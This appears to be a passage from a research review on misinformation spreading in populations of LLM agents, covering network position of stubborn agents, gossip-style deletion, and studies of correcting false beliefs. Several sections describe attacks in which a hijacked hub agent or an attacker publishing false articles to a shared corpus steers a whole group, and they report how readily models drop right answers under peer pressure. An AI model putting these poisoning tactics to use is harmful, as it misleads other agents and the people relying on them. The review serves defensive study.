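A stubborn agent's position can matter as much as the number of such agents. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated the same game with thousands of agents, using choice rules taken from four language models. In a network of 10,000 agents where a few had many more links than the rest, the median share of stubborn agents needed to overturn a name was 3 percent when they held the most connected positions, 16 percent when they were placed at random, and 35 percent when they held the least connected positions. A defender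 would presumably also have the most influence at a hub, but an attacker that took control of that agent would gain the same influence.

The simulations also show that slower agreement doesn't necessarily make a group safer. For three of the four models, agents with only four neighbours each took longer to agree on a name than agents that could meet anyone, up to 12 times as long in one case. Yet it usually took fewer committed agents to overturn the agreement in the sparse network. With rules taken from GPT-4o, the median share needed to overturn the name the model preferred was 12 percent in the sparse network and 17 percent in the fully connected one. For Llama 3.1 70B's preferred names, the share needed was higher in the sparse network.

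In the averaging model from earlier, if one stubborn defender faces one stubborn attacker, everyone gives every agent equal weight, and the honest agents have no anchoring, then their confidence in the attacker's claim approaches 50 percent instead of 100. With two defenders it approaches 33 percent. These levels don't depend on the number of other agents or on who is right, so if the supposed attacker is telling the truth, one mistaken defender will keep the group at 50 percent confidence in a true claim. A safer defender would hold firm against its peers but change its mind when a test or document contradicted it. The committed agents in these experiments never changed their minds, so the results don't show how well such a defender would do.

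## Whether a false belief can be removed once the group holds it

Slowing the spread of a false belief is most valuable if the belief becomes harder to remove the longer a group holds it. If a correction worked as well in round 20 as in round 2, slower spread would only limit the harm done before the correction. Experiments have barely tested the timing of corrections. There is more evidence on why a false belief persists after its source is gone.

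### Deleting an entry from a gossip network

Database engineers ran into a version of this problem in the 1980s. Servers in a gossip network pass on the entries they have, but not the fact that an entry was deleted. If one server deletes an outdated address, the next server to contact it still has the address and copies it back.

To remove an entry from every server, Demers and colleagues replaced it with a "death certificate", a timestamped record of the deletion that spreads like any other update. When a server has both the certificate and an older copy of the entry, it removes the copy.

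Certificates take up storage, so servers eventually have to discard them. They could wait until every server has received a certificate, but in a network of several hundred servers, one was often down for hours or days. They could instead discard certificates after a fixed time, such as 30 days, but an outdated copy that turned up afterwards would spread again.

The engineers' compromise was for every server to keep a certificate for a short time, after which a few randomly chosen servers would keep "dormant" copies. If an outdated entry reaches one of these servers, the certificate becomes active and spreads again. It keeps its original date, so it doesn't cancel an entry that someone has legitimately restored since. Suppose n servers have enough storage to keep all certificates for τ days. If they keep them everywhere for only τ₁ days, then r servers can keep each dormant copy for a further

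$$\tau_2 = \frac{(\tau-\tau_1)\,n}{r}$$

days. With 300 servers, cutting the general period from 30 days to 15 pays for dormant copies on four servers for another 1,125 days, or about three years. The method fails if the network grows so large that certificates need longer than τ₁ to reach every server. Outdated entries then keep reactivating old certificates, and the extra traffic slows the new ones further.

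Deleting a false message from one agent's context leaves copies in the other agents' memories and files. Servers that store copies of the same data can also hold outdated versions, but a server automatically replaces its version with one that has a later timestamp, whereas an agent can read a correction and reject it.

### The race between a claim and its correction

Suppose a false claim starts with one agent and doubles every round, so that 2ᵏ agents hold it after k rounds. If a correction then starts with one agent and also doubles every round, the false claim will have 2ᵏ times as many holders as the correction for as long as both keep doubling. Each round of delay matters more than the last, because the claim gains one adopter in the first round, two in the second and 512 in the tenth.

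In a small group, nearly every agent soon holds the false claim. In the six-agent mesh from earlier, with β at 0.37, this takes three rounds. Delaying the correction beyond that adds almost no adopters, but the group spends longer acting on the claim.

The lasting cost of delay depends on whether agents change their minds. If every agent accepts the correction on reading it and never goes back, the whole group recovers, and starting k rounds late only postpones the recovery by k rounds. If agents instead keep whichever version they read first, the share of a large group that ends up with the truth is about

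$$\frac{1}{1+2^k}$$

This is 50 percent without a delay, 33 percent after one round and 11 percent after three. Real agents probably fall between these extremes, so we need to know how much harder it is to correct an agent that has adopted a claim than to inform one that hasn't.

In *When Truth Is Distributed*, a true report and a lie both circulated from the start, and the lie spread more easily. By the next round, 83 percent of the agents that began with only the true report had also picked up the lie, while only 38 percent of those that began with only the lie had picked up the true report. Among agents that had both, fewer than 45 percent voted for the truth, so reading the true report often failed to undo the lie.

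### What a late correction has to undo

Xie and colleagues intervened at three points in a team's work and counted the "polluted rounds" before each intervention.

| Intervention | Agent corrected | Polluted rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Step 2 | Architect | 1.0 |
| Step 4 | Quality engineer | 2.9 |
| Step 6 | Architect | 3.9 |

The researchers present this as evidence that correction becomes harder with time, but the measure covers only the erroneous material agents produced before the intervention, so it would rise with delay even if every correction worked immediately. It doesn't show whether the agents accepted the correction, how long they took or whether the false claim came back. It also doesn't show that each further delay added more polluted rounds than the last, since the first two-step delay added 1.9 and the next added 1.0.

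Their explanation of why delay should matter is still plausible. By the time a correction arrives, other agents may have written designs and code that depend on the false claim. An agent that accepts the correction then has to find and redo that work, and if it misses some, the error stays in the product even though no agent believes the claim any more.

Early agreement may also make agents more resistant to correction. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that agents that agree too early are more likely to ignore later corrections. But agents also sometimes ignore corrections first and agree too early afterwards. Difficult questions might cause both problems, so this pattern doesn't establish that early agreement causes the resistance.

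### Are models easier to mislead than to correct?

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, compared how easily peers mislead a model with how easily they correct it, using four small open-weight models and 2,500 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered alone, read the answers of six scripted peers, given without reasons, and then answered again. The table shows the results when all six peers agreed.

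| Model | Right answers lost when peers were wrong | Wrong answers corrected when peers were right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.5% | 98.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 61.3% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 18.4% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.6% | 59.0% |
| All four | 62.9% | 51.5% |

The gap is much larger in the researchers' main comparison, which measured both effects against a condition in which the peers disagreed. Unanimous wrong peers increased the loss of right answers by 47 percentage points, while unanimous right peers increased corrections by 19 points.

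Including the baseline exaggerates the difference. In the baseline, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, so the right answer had the most support. This helped models that started out right keep their answers and led many that started out wrong to correct theirs. Without the baseline, the gap is 11 points, and for Qwen it slightly favours correction.

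Qu and colleagues acknowledge that the questions a model first got wrong were probably also harder. One of their follow-up results helps to remove this problem. On questions that models had initially got wrong, 57 percent of answers switched to a different wrong answer when all the peers agreed on it, and about 52 percent switched to the right answer when all the peers agreed on that. Models thus followed unanimous peers about as readily when the peers were wrong as when they were right. This is a serious weakness, but it doesn't put corrections at a large disadvantage.

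The experiment also provides little evidence about the effect of delaying a correction, because the wrong answers were the models' own recent mistakes rather than beliefs they had adopted from a group and relied on for several rounds.

Its more relevant test is of step-by-step reasoning, which reduced the loss of right answers from 64 to 37 percent when all the peers were wrong, but also made models less likely to accept a correction. The researchers suggest that a model keeps following its earlier reasoning because that reasoning remains in the conversation. If so, an agent that has already written several arguments for a false claim would be harder to correct than one that has only just accepted it.

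### Whether the belief survives the conversation

Two studies from 2026 examine the Mandela effect, in which many people share the same false memory. The name comes from people who wrongly remembered Nelson Mandela dying in prison in the 1980s.

*When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (Xu, An and colleagues, 2026) introduced ManBench, a benchmark built from 4,838 multiple-choice questions. Each of 13 models answered alone and then read a discussion in which other agents supported a plausible wrong answer with misleading evidence. In one condition, the model answered again immediately, and in another it answered later in a new conversation, with only a summary of the discussion's conclusions. The table shows how many initially right answers became wrong when the other agents had no special roles.

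| Model | Immediately | Later, from a summary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53% | 22% |
| Qwen3-235B | 67% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 53% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 85% |

12 of the 13 models recovered some right answers once the discussion was taken away, even without any correction. GPT-5, which made the fewest mistakes when working alone, recovered almost completely. But every model except GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B was still misled at least 70 percent as often as it was at first. The summary misled Llama 3.1 8B more often than the full discussion did, perhaps because it stated the false conclusion without the weak evidence behind it.

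Xu and colleagues also report that their mitigations reduced the effect by an average of 74.4 percent. In one prompt, they told agents to rely on their own knowledge and justify any change of mind, and in another, to examine how the group was trying to persuade them. For GPT-4o, the first prompt reduced the immediate loss of right answers from 46 to 18 percent. These mitigations make a model harder to mislead, so the 74.4 percent figure doesn't show how well a late correction would remove a false belief the model already holds.

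The researchers also fine-tuned models to resist false accounts. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B only on examples of resistance, it abandoned 38.5 percent of its right answers after peers agreed with them. Such a model would probably reject corrections too. Adding examples in which the model accepted good guidance reduced that figure to 1.1 percent and kept most of the protection against false accounts. This looks better than the tradeoff Hussain and Nielbo found with prompts. But the 1.1 percent covers only answers that were already right, so it doesn't measure how often the model accepted a correction.

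### What remains after the source leaves

In the October study, Yu and colleagues gave each agent private notes and access to a shared collection of web pages. Each round, the attacker published an article supporting its false claim, and so did every honest agent that accepted the claim. In some runs, the attacker stopped before round 5, but the articles and notes remained.

Removing the attacker had almost no effect on how widely the false belief was accepted. Between rounds 5 and 10, acceptance changed by less than one percentage point at every level of plausibility in both models tested. Acceptance ended at most 2.6 points higher when the attacker stayed active than when it was removed.

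The attacker's articles probably sustained the false belief. Among Qwen3-8B agents with only web search, 85 percent accepted the false claims, compared with 27.5 percent of those with only conversation. The rate was 6.6 percent with only private notes, but those agents had received no false evidence to write down, so this doesn't show that notes are harmless. Acceptance was still 83 percent when honest agents published nothing, so the attacker's articles were enough on their own.

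False beliefs also carried over into later work. After the discussions, the researchers asked agents to recommend items such as smart wristbands. Depending on the model, 15 to 76 percent of the answers included the invented item. Letting agents search again lowered these rates by at most 5.4 percentage points, because they could still find the false articles.

The researchers then tested corrections in groups of Qwen3-8B agents, starting after round 5, when the attacker had already stopped.

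| Correction | Honest agents accepting the claim at round 10 | Claims that every honest agent accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 81.5% |
| One article disputing the claim | 57.1% | 53.0% |
| Notice sent to every honest agent | 27.8% | 10.9% |

The notice reached every agent, but it said only that a review had found the claim false and gave no evidence. The article gave reasons, but agents had to find it by searching. By then, the attacker could have published five articles and the honest agents another 25, and each search returned only three results. Reaching every agent therefore seems to have mattered more than giving reasons, although the notice's official wording may also have helped.

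Late corrections could be harder because each round of delay adds more false articles that compete with them. But the earliest articles may do most of the damage. In a separate test with ten search results, one false article was enough for 88 percent acceptance, and five or more raised it to at least 98 percent. The correction experiment doesn't show how much the delay mattered, because all the corrections began at the same point. It also ended at round 10, too soon to tell whether the remaining articles would lead corrected agents to accept the false belief again.

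### Why a wrong herd might be easy to overturn

In the economic herding models described earlier, one public signal can break a wrong herd no matter how many agents have joined it, so a late correction should work as well as an early one.

The notice in Yu and colleagues' experiment gives this view some support, since a single message with no evidence cut acceptance of the false claims by about two-thirds. But Qwen3-8B accepted only 4.1 percent of the claims when it saw them without any discussion or articles. If the notice had made every agent rely on its own judgement, acceptance should have fallen close to that level, but it fell only to 27.8 percent. Some agents may have counted repeated articles as independent evidence, as in naive herding.

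A false consensus often doesn't fade on its own. Groups of models that herded when choosing songs did not reliably drift back towards their independent preferences, and Banerjee and Moghaddas's simulated groups kept a belief after the agents that had established it were gone. Neither result contradicts herding theory, because the agents received no new evidence against the group's choice.

Researchers could test the effect of delay directly by repeating Yu and colleagues' experiment and giving different groups the same notice after round 1, 3, 6 or 12. The attacker should stop when the notice arrives, and every group should then continue for the same number of rounds. If the same share of adopters drops the claim regardless of the delay, delay only postpones recovery. If the share is smaller after longer delays, researchers could repeat the test without stored articles to see whether the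 articles are responsible.

### Which conditions favour correction

Correction should be easiest soon after a false claim appears in a chat, if the attacker has left and no work depends on the claim yet. A correction notice can then reach every agent in one round, and it will be more convincing if agents can check the facts themselves. Models that know the subject well may recover once they no longer see the discussion, as GPT-5 did.

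A false belief is probably much harder to correct once it has spread into files, summaries and finished work. Agents can find it again after accepting a correction, and they may mistake its many copies for independent sources. An attacker who keeps adding copies makes this worse. False beliefs about private facts that a model can't check from memory are also harder to correct.

Developers could adapt the death certificate to these cases. The system would attach a correction to every stored copy of the claim it can find and show the correction whenever an agent retrieves a copy. The correction should include dated evidence, so that agents can check it and newer facts can replace it. As with the database, the system would have to keep the correction for as long as an old copy might turn up.
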